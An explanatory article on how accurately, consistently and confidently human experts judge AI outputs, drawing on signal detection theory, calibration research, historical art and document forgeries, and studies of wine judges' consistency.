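# How well human experts judge the quality, origin and flaws of AI outputs

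## What makes an expert judge accurate, consistent and well calibrated

An expert judge is a person with training or long experience in a field who evaluates items from that field, such as a radiologist reading a scan or an editor reading a manuscript. More and more of these items come from AI models. Developers hire specialists to grade their models' answers, publishers ask editors whether a person wrote a submission, courts hear specialists on whether a recording is genuine, and hospitals rely on doctors to catch mistakes in AI-drafted notes. Research on expert judgment long predates these uses, and most of the tools for measuring how good such judges are come from studies of radiologists, clinicians and weather forecasters.

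Experts are asked whether an AI output is good, who or what made it (its origin), and whether it contains an error. These questions differ in how far anyone can check the answer. A provenance record can sometimes settle a text's origin. Such a record is evidence of an item's history that does not depend on how the item looks or reads, such as signed metadata or a watermark. A wrong drug dose is wrong whatever the reader thinks of it. The quality of an essay is harder to check, because often one judge's verdict can only be compared with another's.

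AI developers rely on people to recognise bad outputs in at least two activities, training on human feedback and red-teaming. In training on human feedback, people compare or rate a model's outputs, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to turn those preferences into a score. The developer then uses that score to train the first model, so if the judges tend to like something for bad reasons, the score can reward it too. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that make an AI system fail or cause harm. The searchers are often specialists in a field such as biology or computer security, and somebody has to decide whether the output they provoked really is a failure.

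### Agreement and truth

Reliability is how closely a judge's verdicts agree when they judge the same item twice. Consensus is how closely different judges agree about the same item. Validity is how closely verdicts match the truth, where the truth is known, and a panel can have none even if its reliability and consensus are perfect.

Suppose three lawyers check ten AI-written summaries of a court's filing rule. The deadline changed from 30 days to 60 last year, but none of the lawyers noticed. Five summaries give the old deadline and five give the new one. All three lawyers pass the summaries that say 30 days and mark the others as errors, and they do the same when they see the summaries again a month later. They agree with each other and are consistent over time, but they misjudge all ten summaries. Adding a fourth lawyer from the same office who also missed the change would make the panel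 look more reliable without making it more accurate.

Unreliability, however, does limit validity. A judge who passes a summary in March and flags it in April was wrong one of those times. If a judge's yes-or-no verdicts flip on 20% of repeated items, average accuracy over the two rounds cannot exceed 90%. Experts do flip, as wine judges often do when they unknowingly taste the same wine again. The loss of accuracy can be large. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) recounts an experiment, published by Goldberg in 1970, in which 29 clinicians used personality test profiles to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic. Goldberg fitted a simple statistical model to each clinician's past verdicts, then compared the model with the clinician on new cases. The models almost always did better than the clinicians they imitated, even though their only advantage was applying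 the same weights every time.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tried to rate judges without an answer key. Their index divides discrimination (how differently a judge responds to different items) by inconsistency (how differently the judge responds to the same item on separate occasions). To see whether the index tracks skill, they used tasks where the right answer is beyond dispute. Twenty students did sums and multiplications in their heads, and twelve golfers putted at a target. The index's ranking of the students correlated 0.46 with their true accuracy, and for the golfers the figure was 0.68. The index is therefore useful but far from a substitute for knowing the right answers. People who do a task well will score high, but so would the three lawyers, and Weiss and colleagues acknowledge that a high score does not show that the task was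 done correctly.

Consensus did better in the same experiments, where people whose answers were close to the group average also tended to be close to the correct answer. But these were students doing arithmetic and golfers playing golf, who broadly knew what they were doing. The method fails when a whole group shares a mistake. Weiss and colleagues note that this could happen even in arithmetic, if everyone rounds the numbers in the same way before multiplying. For a new kind of AI output, nobody knows in advance whether the experts broadly know what they are doing or share a mistake.

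### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for saying "fake"

When the correct answers are known, two rates measure the accuracy of a judge who answers yes or no. The hit rate is the share of fake, AI-made or flawed items that the judge correctly flags. The false alarm rate is the share of genuine, human-made or sound items that the judge wrongly flags. Both are needed, because a judge who flags every item has a hit rate of 100% but also a false alarm rate of 100%.

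Signal detection theory is the standard way to interpret the two numbers together. Each item gives the judge a stronger or weaker impression that it is fake. AI-made items give a stronger impression on average, but the AI and human groups overlap because some human writing is flat and formulaic and some machine writing isn't. The judge picks a threshold and calls anything above it fake. The verdicts therefore depend on how far apart the two groups are on this scale and, separately, on where the judge sets the threshold.

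The distance between the groups is the judge's sensitivity, written d' and pronounced "d-prime":

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% about −1. A d' of 0 means the judge cannot tell the groups apart. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives an example in which the groups lie two standard deviations apart and a low threshold produces a hit rate of 93% and a false alarm rate of 31%. Moving the threshold without changing the distance between the groups produces the other rows below.

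| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average genuine item | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (quick to say "fake") | 93% | 31% | 2.0 |
| 1.0 (neutral) | 84% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 1.5 (slow to say "fake") | 69% | 7% | 2.0 |

Anyone comparing hit rates would call the judge in the top row the sharpest of the three. They all see equally well.

This confusion had practical consequences in medicine. In 1949 Garland, then president of the Radiological Society of North America, told its members that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently, which the profession found disturbing and hard to explain. Stanislaw and Todorov attribute the disagreement partly to radiologists having different thresholds. The remedy was to read all the images with a low threshold, then reread the positives with a high one. Factory inspectors who catch fewer faulty items late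 in a shift have usually become more reluctant to call an item faulty, while their eyesight is as good as it was at the start, so a remedy aimed at eyesight would fail.

The formula assumes that impressions in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. If they don't, d' will change as the threshold moves. To test this assumption, judges have to give graded answers ("probably AI", "certainly AI") rather than just yes or no.

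How often a judge's flags are correct also depends on the base rate, the share of fakes, AI items or flawed items among everything judged. An editor might be right about 75% of AI-made texts and 75% of human-written ones. If 5% of 10,000 submissions were AI-made, that editor would flag 375 of the 500 AI-made texts and 2,375 of the 9,500 human-written ones. Only about 14% of the 2,750 flags would be correct, and the rest would fall on authors who wrote their own work.

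In a laboratory test with half the items AI-made, the same editor, with the same skill, would be right in 75% of flags. At the lower base rate of 5%, the editor's "human" verdicts look very accurate, because over 98% of the texts the editor lets through are human. A colleague who never flags anything would be right 95% of the time overall, against the editor's 75%, but would catch no AI text. For half of the editor's flags to be right at this base rate, with the hit rate still at 75%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 25% to about 4%.

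The quick judge in the table above has much better perception than the editor, whose d' is 1.35, but would do no better here. At a 5% base rate, 14% of the quick judge's flags are correct, compared with 35% of the slow judge's. The threshold matters a great deal when fakes are rare. Experts have a poor record of allowing for base rates. Kahneman and Klein cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who in 1954 reviewed about 20 comparisons of human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with simple statistical ones. He attributed the humans' worse results partly to their habit of ignoring base rates when they discussed a particular patient.

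Experiments on AI text often remove the effect of the judge's threshold by showing a pair of items, one human and one AI-made, and asking which is which. Percent correct is then a fair measure of sensitivity, as long as the judge doesn't favour one side of the screen. But comparing two items is easier than judging one. By the conversion in Stanislaw and Todorov, the editor who judges 75% of single manuscripts correctly would get about 83% of pairs right. A publisher who reads "83% accurate" in such a study should therefore expect lower accuracy from an editor judging a single manuscript.

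### Confidence that matches accuracy

A judge is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches their accuracy, so that 80% of the answers they give with 80% confidence are right. A well-calibrated expert gives more information by saying "I'm 80% sure a machine wrote this" than by saying only "machine".

The usual score for such statements comes from the US Weather Bureau. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a scheme that would not tempt forecasters to announce something other than what they believed. For each possible answer, take the probability the judge gave it, subtract 1 if that answer was true and 0 if it wasn't, and square the result. Add these up for the item and average over all items. A perfect judge scores 0 and the worst possible judge scores 2. (Many later users count only one of the two answers in a yes-or-no question,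 which halves everything.)

Suppose a judge is right on 80% of items. If the judge states 80% confidence each time, the Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.08 for a correct answer and 1.28 for a wrong one, for an average of 0.32. If the judge claims certainty each time, the score is 0 for a correct answer and 2 for a wrong one, so overstating confidence worsens the average to 0.40. Brier also compared a series of 85 rain forecasts with the weather that followed. When the forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained about half the time.

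A judge can be perfectly calibrated without reading any submissions, though. If 5% of submissions are AI-written, a judge who gives every one a 5% chance of being AI gets an excellent Brier score of 0.095. The 75% editor, if certain of every verdict, scores 0.50. Even if the editor gave exactly the right probability with each verdict (14% for a flagged text, under 2% for the rest), the score would be 0.089, barely better than that of the judge who read nothing. A Brier score therefore needs to be compared with the base-rate score to show whether the judge contributed anything.

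Overconfidence, stated confidence that exceeds accuracy, sounds like a single fault. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, show that researchers had used the word for three different ones:

- Overestimation: thinking one did better than one did. A student believes she got five of ten quiz questions right and got three.
- Overplacement: thinking one did better than others. A student guesses that hers was the best score in the class, when half the class beat her.
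- Overprecision: being too certain that one's belief is accurate. Asked for a range that they are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile, people give ranges so narrow that, across such questions, the answer falls inside less than half the time.

Overestimating your own score, overrating yourself against others and being too certain do not go together. Moore and Healy gave 82 people 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and had them spread probabilities over their own possible scores and those of another participant. On the hard quizzes, people overestimated their own score by 0.79 points on average but underrated themselves against the other person by 1.36. On the easy ones, they underestimated their own score by 0.22 and overrated themselves against the other person by 0.48. This happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less.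 Someone who expected to score 5 and scored 1 will guess something in between, and will put a stranger's score closer still to 5. People were too certain at every level of difficulty. Ranges that they held with 90.5% confidence contained the true score 73.1% of the time.

Most people find it hard to tell human from machine writing. If the pattern carries over, an editor who says that others are probably better at spotting AI text may still greatly overestimate their own accuracy, so ranking oneself modestly is not evidence of good calibration. Most studies ask how sure a person is of each answer, and Moore and Healy point out that this cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision, because being too sure of an answer to a two-choice question is both. To separate them, a tester also has to ask judges how many items they think they got right in the whole set.

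### When experience produces skill

Years of practice make some professionals very good judges but leave others with only confidence. Kahneman, who had documented the errors of intuition, and Klein, who admired the intuition of fire commanders, expected to disagree about why, but they agreed that skilled intuition depends on two conditions. The environment must contain regular cues, meaning stable links between what the judge can observe and what is true. The judge must also have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

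Nurses in neonatal intensive care have both regular cues and feedback to learn from. Some can spot a dangerous infection before blood tests show it. They couldn't explain how at first, but researchers who asked them about particular cases identified a set of signs, some of them new to the medical literature. Stock pickers lack regular cues, because if public information predicted a share's future price, the price would already reflect it. Feedback can also mislead, in what the psychologist Robin Hogarth called wicked environments. His example is an early twentieth-century physician who predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined them by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and made his predictions come true.

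Experts who judge the origin of a text often get little reliable feedback. An editor who rejects a story as machine-written seldom finds out whether it was. An author's denial doesn't settle the question, because an author who had used AI would deny it too. The editor also doesn't hear about the AI-written stories that went undetected, so the cases that do come to light, through an occasional confession, are mostly ones the editor already suspected. The editor's position is close to the physician's. The cues may also be unstable, since developers keep replacing their models and a giveaway in one may be missing from the next.

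*Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2025) tested whether feedback helps people tell AI text from human text. The 254 participants were Czech speakers, most of them students and none chosen for expertise. Each saw 17 pairs of passages of about 100 words. In each pair, a person had written one passage, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had written the other as a continuation of the same source text. One group learned after every pair whether they had been right, while the other had to wait until the end. The group with immediate feedback got 65.1% of pairs right and the other group got 55.4%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

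Without feedback, the more confident participants were on a seven-point scale, the less likely they were to be correct, and at the highest rating they did worse than chance. Several were consistently wrong because they noticed a difference between the texts but confused which were human and which were AI. Many seem to have assumed that AI prose is stiff and hard to read, so fluent AI passages fooled them. With feedback, more confident answers were more likely to be correct, although this trend fell just short of statistical significance. Average confidence was nearly the same in both groups (4.2 with feedback, 4.3 without), so the groups differed mainly in which answers they were confident about.

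The study tested lay readers on one model in a single short session, so its percentages are weak evidence of how professional editors would do with the models of late 2026. But the miscalibration extends beyond Czech students. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that people struggle to match their confidence to their accuracy. Milička and colleagues' results also conflict somewhat with those of Moore and Healy, whose participants got full results after each of 18 quizzes and never became better at estimating their scores. This is probably because feedback helps when there is a stable pattern to learn. Each of Moore and Healy's quizzes brought new questions at an unpredictable level of difficulty, whereas Milička and colleagues drew every machine passage from the same model, so readers could learn its habits.

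Judges also cannot tell by introspection whether an intuition is sound. Kahneman and Klein argue that sound and baseless intuitions feel the same, and that confidence depends heavily on how well the evidence fits together, whatever its quality. For example, an editor may count an essay's tidy paragraphs, similar sentence lengths and neat ending as three signs of AI, although a careful student who follows the textbook could produce all three.

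Real expertise in one task can make people overconfident in a neighbouring one. Kahneman and Klein call this uneven skill fractionated expertise, and think it is the rule among professionals. Auditors who are good with hard figures such as accounts receivable, for example, may be much less good at noticing signs of fraud. An editor has had thousands of chances to learn which manuscripts readers will like and perhaps none to learn which ones a machine wrote, but feels equally competent at both tasks. Credentials do not show where a person's skill ends. For a related reason, Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, warn about studies that identify experts by reputation. They also note that some definitions of expertise require superior performance that a person can reproduce. For a judge of origin or hidden errors, that means a record on items with known answers.

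## How forged paintings and documents got past specialists

Specialists who attribute paintings and documents rarely learn whether they were right. When they do, it is mostly through a scandal, in which a forger confessed or a chemist found a material that did not exist at the supposed date. Historians could then reconstruct what the specialists had seen, what they had compared it with and why they believed it. Good records survive for the "Vermeers" of the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren, the "Van Goghs" of the Berlin dealer Otto Wacker, the Hitler Diaries, and the paintings of the German forger Wolfgang Beltracchi.

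### A Vermeer made to fit a theory

In 1937 Abraham Bredius, an art historian in his eighties who had studied Vermeer for much of his life, mistook a forgery by Han van Meegeren for a Vermeer. The large painting showed Christ at supper with two disciples at Emmaus. Van Meegeren had painted it in the south of France, and a lawyer who claimed to act for a Dutch family's estate showed it to Bredius. Bredius announced the find in the *Burlington Magazine*, a leading art journal, calling it "quite different" from all Vermeer's other paintings "and yet every inch a Vermeer" (reprinted on the website Essential Vermeer). The Boijmans museum in Rotterdam paid 520,000 guilders for it, and Bredius himself gave some of the money.

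The picture's religious subject protected it because there was almost nothing to compare it with. Van Meegeren had first practised on domestic interiors, Vermeer's usual subject, but a buyer could have compared those with originals in museums. According to Studio International (1967), scholars before 1937 knew of only one religious painting that might be a Vermeer, and they did not all accept it.

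Bredius instead had a theory. Scholars had long suspected that Vermeer visited Italy as a young man and was influenced by Caravaggio. Richardson (1950), in *The Van Meegeren affair*, writes that specialists of the 1930s also believed in a lost series of pictures for the meeting-place of a secret religious society. Larry Silver, reviewing a biography of the forger for caa.reviews, writes that Bredius was himself looking for lost early Vermeers with Catholic and Caravaggist features. Van Meegeren based his composition on a painting by Caravaggio.

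The painting's fit with the theory that Vermeer had studied in Italy impressed people more than it should have. Both a lost religious Vermeer and a forgery by someone who had read the same books would match the theory, so the match could not help anyone decide between them. The reasoning soon became circular, as people used the painting to support the theory. Time's *Art from a Linen Closet*, published when the painting was new to the public, treated its likeness to a Caravaggio in Italy as strong evidence that Vermeer had studied there.

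Van Meegeren had also prepared for a physical examination. Oil paint takes decades to harden, and Winterthur's *Han van Meegeren* describes a test used at the time in which the examiner swabbed the surface with alcohol and tried to push in a heated needle. Van Meegeren mixed his pigments with Bakelite, an early plastic, and baked the canvas until the paint was hard. He used a seventeenth-century canvas, scraping off the original picture but keeping its cracks, and filled the new cracks with ink so that they seemed to hold old dirt.

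Some of the Vermeers that specialists used as a standard for judging others were not genuine. The Wilson Quarterly's *Old Master, New Mimic* puts the number of accepted Vermeers in Bredius's day at roughly 50, against 35 now. In 1935 his pupil Dirk Hannema, the director of the Boijmans, exhibited fifteen supposed Vermeers, of which six were not authentic. Van Meegeren may have made some of the false ones then in circulation. Silver finds that Jonathan Lopez's biography makes a strong case that Van Meegeren had a hand in fake Vermeers that an American collector bought in the 1920s. If so, he had spent a decade altering the standard that experts would later use to judge his work.

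Van Meegeren went on to sell at least five more religious "Vermeers". Richardson calls them "blatant horrors" and finds their success harder to explain than that of the first, the Emmaus picture. The most likely reason is that scholars now accepted the Emmaus as a Vermeer and compared new pictures with it. The later forgeries looked a good deal like the Emmaus, though little like the Vermeers known in 1930. Van Meegeren exploited this by painting a head of Christ, selling it, and then "finding" a Last Supper for which the head appeared to be a study. The Last Supper sold for 1.6 million guilders, three times the price of the Emmaus. The war also helped him, because many museums had put their real Vermeers into storage.

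The forgeries came to light because Van Meegeren confessed, not because a connoisseur detected them. In May 1945 investigators traced a "Vermeer" in Hermann Göring's collection to him and arrested him for selling a Dutch treasure to the enemy. He said he had painted it himself. Nobody believed him at first, so he painted another under guard, and chemists found a synthetic resin of the Bakelite family in his earlier pictures. The Art Newspaper reports that they also found modern cobalt blue in Göring's picture, whereas in the Emmaus picture he had used natural ultramarine, as Vermeer would have done. A much later analysis found nineteenth-century pigments in the Emmaus picture as well, according to CODART's *New facts on forged Vermeer painting*. Even after the trial, the Brussels restorer Jean Decoen argued in a 1951 book that the Emmaus picture was a real Vermeer.

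### Certificates for 33 Van Goghs

Otto Wacker, a former dancer who became an art dealer in Berlin, began selling Van Goghs that nobody had seen before in the mid-1920s. He said they came from a Russian aristocrat who had smuggled them to Switzerland and had to stay anonymous to protect relatives in the Soviet Union. Jacob-Baart de la Faille, who was compiling the standard catalogue of Van Gogh's work, certified them as genuine, as did the critic Julius Meier-Graefe. Feilchenfeldt, in *Van Gogh fakes* (1989), thinks both men trusted Wacker personally. The galleries that bought from him trusted the certificates. A buyer might therefore have treated the dealer, the two experts and several respected galleries as separate evidence that a picture was genuine, when most of their confidence rested on Wacker's word.

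The pictures also looked right to people who knew Van Gogh's work well, because the forger, probably Wacker's brother Leonhard, had mostly copied real Van Goghs. Stefan Koldehoff's catalogue *The Wacker forgeries* (2002) matches almost every fake to an original that the brothers could have seen, in person or in reproduction. In one still life, the copyist mistook Van Gogh's potatoes for bread rolls. De la Faille defended a picture of haystacks because it matched a description in one of Van Gogh's letters, but the letters had been published, so a forger could have read them.

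In January 1928 the Berlin gallery Paul Cassirer was about to open a Van Gogh exhibition and had hung everything except four canvases still to come from Wacker. When they arrived, the staff stood them on the floor beneath the gaps. Grete Ring, who ran the gallery with Walter Feilchenfeldt, the father of the historian, noticed them as she walked past. She called Feilchenfeldt over, and they agreed that all four were fakes. De la Faille's catalogue had just appeared, so it was easy to look up what else had come from Wacker or from an unnamed Swiss collection, and there were 33 suspect paintings.

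Wacker's trial for fraud in 1932 put the specialists in the witness box. Historians now regard all 33 pictures as fakes.

| Witness | Verdict in court |
|---|---|
| De la Faille, author of the catalogue | Five of the 33 genuine |
| Meier-Graefe, critic | All fake, and he had been wrong |
| Hans Rosenhagen, critic | Inferior but genuine |
| H. P. Bremmer, adviser to the collector Helene Kröller-Müller | Eight genuine, eight fake |
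| Ludwig Justi, director of Berlin's Nationalgalerie | All fake |

Bremmer told the court that only inner perception could separate real from false. De la Faille had listed all the pictures as genuine in 1928 and all of them as fake in 1930. Feilchenfeldt thinks de la Faille first changed his mind because Van Gogh's nephew wrote to him in March 1928 to say that he could find no trace of the thirty or so pictures in the family's papers. By 1939 de la Faille was accepting seven as genuine again. If Feilchenfeldt is right, de la Faille was most accurate when he relied on sales records and became less accurate when he went back to studying the paintings.

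Money may have influenced de la Faille's judgement. *The Wacker forgeries* cites research on his financial interest in one of the pictures he accepted again as genuine, a road with two poplars. National loyalty may also have played a part. In his 1939 catalogue, de la Faille stressed that several Dutch experts shared his view, while the German specialists rejected every picture. When experts divide by country, agreement among those from the same country is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

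Technical witnesses did better, but one of them may have used a forgery as his comparison picture. The painter A. M. de Wild found resin in the suspect paint that Van Gogh's own paint did not contain. The restorer Kurt Wehlte showed the court X-rays of a supposedly genuine Van Gogh and a Wacker picture, which plainly differed in technique. The 1970 edition of the standard catalogue classed the supposedly genuine picture as a forgery. Feilchenfeldt points out that if this was right, Wehlte had shown only that the two canvases came from different forgers.

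The court convicted Wacker, who eventually received 19 months in prison, but some of his pictures were still accepted as authentic. The Kröller-Müller Museum kept its Wacker seascape on display until 1947, according to The Art Newspaper (2026). The 1970 catalogue still listed another Wacker picture as authentic, as did a 1996 survey by the Van Gogh scholar Jan Hulsker.

### Handwriting checked against the forger's own

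In April 1982 two journalists from the West German magazine *Stern* showed the country's Federal Archives some loose sheets that appeared to be in Hitler's handwriting. They did not mention that their colleague Gerd Heidemann was buying supposed Hitler diaries. The diaries were forgeries by Konrad Kujau. Henke, the archivist who received the sheets, recalls in *Revealing the Forged Hitler Diaries* (1984) that nothing on them showed which office they had come from, so historians had nothing to check. He recommended handwriting and scientific experts.

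The police laboratory of Rhineland-Palatinate concluded that the papers seemed to be in Hitler's hand. An American examiner agreed, as did Max Frei-Sulzer, a Swiss examiner who had once led the forensic department of the Zurich police. According to an account quoted by HuffPost, Frei-Sulzer received photocopies of two of the magazine's documents and several sets of comparison writing. Kujau had also written one of those sets, which came from Heidemann's private collection.

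An examiner who compares two samples is judging whether the same person wrote both. In part of the material Frei-Sulzer examined, Kujau had written both. Frei-Sulzer assumed the comparison sample was Hitler's, so he could have made every measurement correctly and still reached a false conclusion. A publisher can make the same mistake today by comparing a suspicious story with the author's earlier ones. If an AI model wrote those too, a close match in style will look like proof of a human author.

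Bad samples explain only part of the failure. Henke writes that the police also had real Hitler autographs from the Federal Archives and still got it wrong. The American examiner, Ordway Hilton, could not read German. Examiners who later used authenticated samples did see differences. EBSCO's *Hitler Diaries hoax* mentions that the strokes in the diaries were less bold than Hitler's and that the sentences stayed level at the end, where his normally drooped.

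*Stern* also overstated the verdicts it had. In April 1983 Hans Booms, the head of the archives, said that his office had pronounced eight documents genuine. The Christian Science Monitor's *New twist swells uproar over alleged Hitler diaries* reports that only one of them seemed to him to come from the diaries, yet the magazine was about to publish extracts from sixty volumes. On 28 March a government scientist had also warned Heidemann that at least one sheet might contain paper whiteners unknown in Hitler's lifetime. The scientist wanted a paper chemist's opinion before deciding, but *Stern* announced the diaries on 22 April without waiting for it.

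Once the archives had whole volumes to read, they exposed the forgery in about a week. Henke and his colleague Klaus Oldenhage examined the volumes separately so that neither would influence the other. They found a law that nobody had ever issued and a minister with a title he did not yet hold. In one entry, General von Epp congratulates Hitler on fifty years in the army, although Hitler was then 48. In a postwar collection of Hitler's speeches that Kujau had used as a source, it was Hitler who sent the telegram congratulating von Epp. Kujau had also copied many of that book's mistakes. Some officials at the interior ministry wanted more than historical arguments, and the federal laboratories found that the paper, binding and ink did not date from the 1930s or early 1940s.

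Henke thought any historian of modern Germany could have spotted the fraud from the contents. *Stern* had such historians on its staff, but reporters and managers who expected a fortune excluded them. The handwriting examiners had answered a narrow question from a few sheets, and the magazine used their answers to settle a much broader one.

### Pigment and labels in the Beltracchi case

In 2006 a company paid 2.8 million euros for *Red Picture with Horses*, supposedly painted in 1914 by the German Expressionist Heinrich Campendonk. The price was an auction record for the artist, according to Goethe-Institut's *A Manual for Deceiving the Experts*. The forger Wolfgang Beltracchi had painted the picture. In March 2008 the Doerner Institute, which analyses artworks, found titanium white in the paint, a pigment that no artist could have used in 1914. Nicholas Eastaugh, a British scientist, confirmed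 the finding later that year. Michalska (2012) reports in *How the detection of titanium white gave away Beltracchi* that, according to Eastaugh, Beltracchi had checked his pigments for titanium white but missed it.

Separate evidence exposed the invented ownership history. The picture had a label on its back naming the collection of Alfred Flechtheim, a well-known dealer of the 1920s. Ralph Jentsch, a specialist on Flechtheim, concluded that the label was forged, and investigators learned that Flechtheim had never used such labels. Accounts differ on the order of events. The Art Newspaper (2011) reports that the labels were the investigators' first warning, while Artdaily's *Swiss-Based Gallery, Artvera's Gallery, Helps Crack Artwork Forgery Ring in Germany* (2010), which gives the version of a gallery involved in the affair, places Jentsch's analysis after both pigment tests.

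The titanium white ruled out 1914 as the date of one painting but did not implicate any others. A false label was not enough to prove a painting was forged, because a dishonest owner might stick one on a genuine work, but it gave investigators a reason to look at other paintings with the same label, whoever was supposed to have painted them. One was a harbour scene attributed to André Derain that Christie's had sold in 2007 for £2 million. Staff at the Berlin state museums' laboratory examined further works with supposed dates between 1905 and 1927, and found titanium white and another group of pigments that were too modern.

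Many buyers had relied on specialists' opinions. In an interview published by TH Köln, the Cologne technical university, the interviewee says some art historians did not look closely because they were so keen to rediscover lost works and, in some cases, because they received large fees for their opinions. Bredius had also wanted to find lost Vermeers, but he contributed to the purchase.

### The specialists who were not fooled

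Some experts saw through these forgeries quickly. According to The American Scholar's *The Faux Arts*, the Amsterdam agent of Duveen, a leading international dealer, dismissed the Emmaus picture as "a rotten fake". Willy Auping, a curator at the Kröller-Müller Museum, wrote in his diary that it was absurd to think Vermeer had painted anything as bad as *The Washing of the Feet*, another Van Meegeren forgery. The Rijksmuseum paid 1.3 million guilders for it. When *Stern* released sample pages of the Hitler diaries, the New York autograph dealer Charles Hamilton said the letters looked "drawn, not written", according to Time's *Hitler's Diaries*.

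These cases count against any claim that connoisseurship is worthless. Ring and Feilchenfeldt provide the best evidence. They recognised by eye forgeries that de la Faille had certified as genuine, and they took their position before any court ruling or laboratory test, against a dealer with whom they were arranging an exhibition. They also had the genuine pictures hanging in the same room. The search through the catalogue began only because Ring had stopped to look. She later argued that human perception should come first, with technical tests as a check on it.

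Correctly doubting a forgery is weaker evidence of skill when nobody knows how often the doubter was wrong. Duveen's firm was proud of rejecting the Emmaus picture, but Silver notes that the same firm had fallen for false Vermeers a decade earlier. Henke complains that some historians called the Hitler Diaries forgeries without having seen a single volume. They were right, but someone who calls every sensational discovery a fake would also have been right about the diaries, and would be wrong about any genuine discovery.

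Memory is unreliable here as well. A correspondent of The Spectator (1951) wrote that he had met no painters who were taken in by Van Meegeren, but this was six years after the confession, when few people would have volunteered that they had been. Auping's diary is better evidence because he wrote it at the time. It also shows that a correct judgment can fail to help anyone. Richardson argues that no expert disagreed with Bredius in print partly because of Bredius's reputation. A museum director who counted published opinions in 1938 would have found a consensus that did not exist in private.

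### Why scandals cannot supply an error rate

Famous failures show how experts go wrong but not how often. Suppose specialists examine 1,000 forgeries and reject 900. The other 100 enter collections, and ten of those are later exposed. Now suppose they examine only 110 forgeries and reject ten, so that 100 again enter collections and ten are later exposed. The public sees ten scandals either way, although specialists caught 90% of the forgeries in the first case and about 9% in the second. To tell the two cases apart, researchers would need to know how many forgeries specialists have rejected and how many remain undetected in collections, and no one has either count.

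The exposed cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Van Meegeren confessed to avoid a charge of collaboration, which could carry the death penalty. He would have had little reason to confess if he had sold only to Dutch museums. Beltracchi was exposed after he overlooked one pigment. Blumenroth, Nieberle and Heydenreich (2014) quote his boast that, having read the scientific reports, he could now paint pictures that nobody would unmask. The boast is unproven, but forgers can learn from published tests. Hulsker thought it would be a miracle if no false Van Goghs had survived undetected, given how many got past most of the experts in the 1920s.

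Wrongful rejections of real Van Goghs are even harder to detect, because there is no forger to confess and any owner would protest a rejection. The Vincent van Gogh Gallery, a reference website, counts 49 works that the 1970 catalogue rejects outright. It also counts 6 that de la Faille rejected and the catalogue's editors accepted, and 17 that he accepted and they rejected. Either he or the editors were wrong about each of those 23 works, but the catalogue can't settle which, since its editors also accepted a Wacker forgery.

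## How consistent wine and art experts are when they judge blind

Unlike art scandals, wine competitions can be used to count judges' errors. If an organiser pours three glasses from one bottle, they deserve the same score, so any difference is an error, even though nobody knows the wine's true quality.

Robert Hodgson, a retired professor of oceanography and statistics, owned a winery in California. According to Whitman College's *Retired professor, winemaker questions wine awards*, he wondered how a wine could win gold at one competition and do badly at others. He persuaded the chief judge of the California State Fair's wine competition to let him study how consistent its judges were.

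### Three glasses from one bottle

In *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008), Hodgson tested between 65 and 70 expert judges a year from 2005 to 2008. Each panel of four judges received a set of 30 wines. Three of the glasses came from the same bottle, but the judges did not know this. About 10% of judges kept their scores for the repeated wine within a single medal group. Another 10% sometimes scored it anywhere from bronze to gold.

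Some of the consistent judges may have been lucky. A judge who picked at random, with equal odds, among no medal, bronze, silver and gold would put all three glasses in the same group one time in 16, or about 6%. Hodgson also compared the differences between wines with the scatter in the scores for whole panels. Only about half of the panels gave awards that depended solely on the quality of the wine.

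Grouping scores into medals makes small differences look large. On the scale of the International Organisation of Vine and Wine (OIV), which many competitions use, silver starts at 85 points and gold at 90, so a judge who gives the same wine 89 and then 90 moves it from silver to gold with a one-point change. But moving from bronze to gold takes at least six points.

The three glasses may not have tasted the same. *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings* (Bodington, 2023) lists reasons why a judge might score the same wine differently each time, including a tired palate, the taste of the previous wine, and changes in temperature or exposure to air. Some judges report being tempted to give a high score to a sharp, dry wine because it is refreshing after several sweeter ones. These effects partly excuse the judges, but they also mean that a winemaker's medal can depend on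 the order in which the wines are tasted.

Hodgson's judges were more consistent about the wines they disliked. Bodington's "vinegar axiom" (*Wine Stars & Bars*, 2025) is that if one glass held pure vinegar, good and poor judges alike would rank it last. A panel may therefore be good at rejecting bad wines whose faults people can taste, but poor at choosing between silver and gold medals.

### Wine judges and other professionals

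Experts in many fields judge inconsistently, but wine judges do worse than most. *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges* (Ashton, 2012) compared studies of wine judging with research on medicine, clinical psychology, business, auditing, personnel management and meteorology. In every field, experts agreed with their own earlier judgments more than they agreed with each other. On average, wine judges scored substantially lower on both measures, and Ashton found little support for calling experienced wine judges experts. Individuals varied enormously in every field, however, so the average is a poor guide to any particular judge.

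Consensus may be low because judges are looking for different things. Bodington reports that when judges talked after a tasting, one had put typicity first (how well a wine represents its type), another quality, and another "I liked it". Some had guessed at the price and scored accordingly, and others gave high ratings because awards keep competitions in business. Judges with different aims could each be reliable and still disagree. Ashton counts consensus as a requirement for expertise, which seems harsh when judges apply such different standards. Requiring reliability is fairer, because a judge who contradicts an earlier verdict on the same bottle has usually failed by his or her own standard.

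Bodington treats each score as one draw from the range of scores that a judge might have given that wine. The range varies by judge and by wine, and each judge in a competition normally scores a wine only once. If a judge's scores for a wine would range from 84 to 92 on repeated tasting, a single 91 is weak evidence that the wine is better than another that scored 88.

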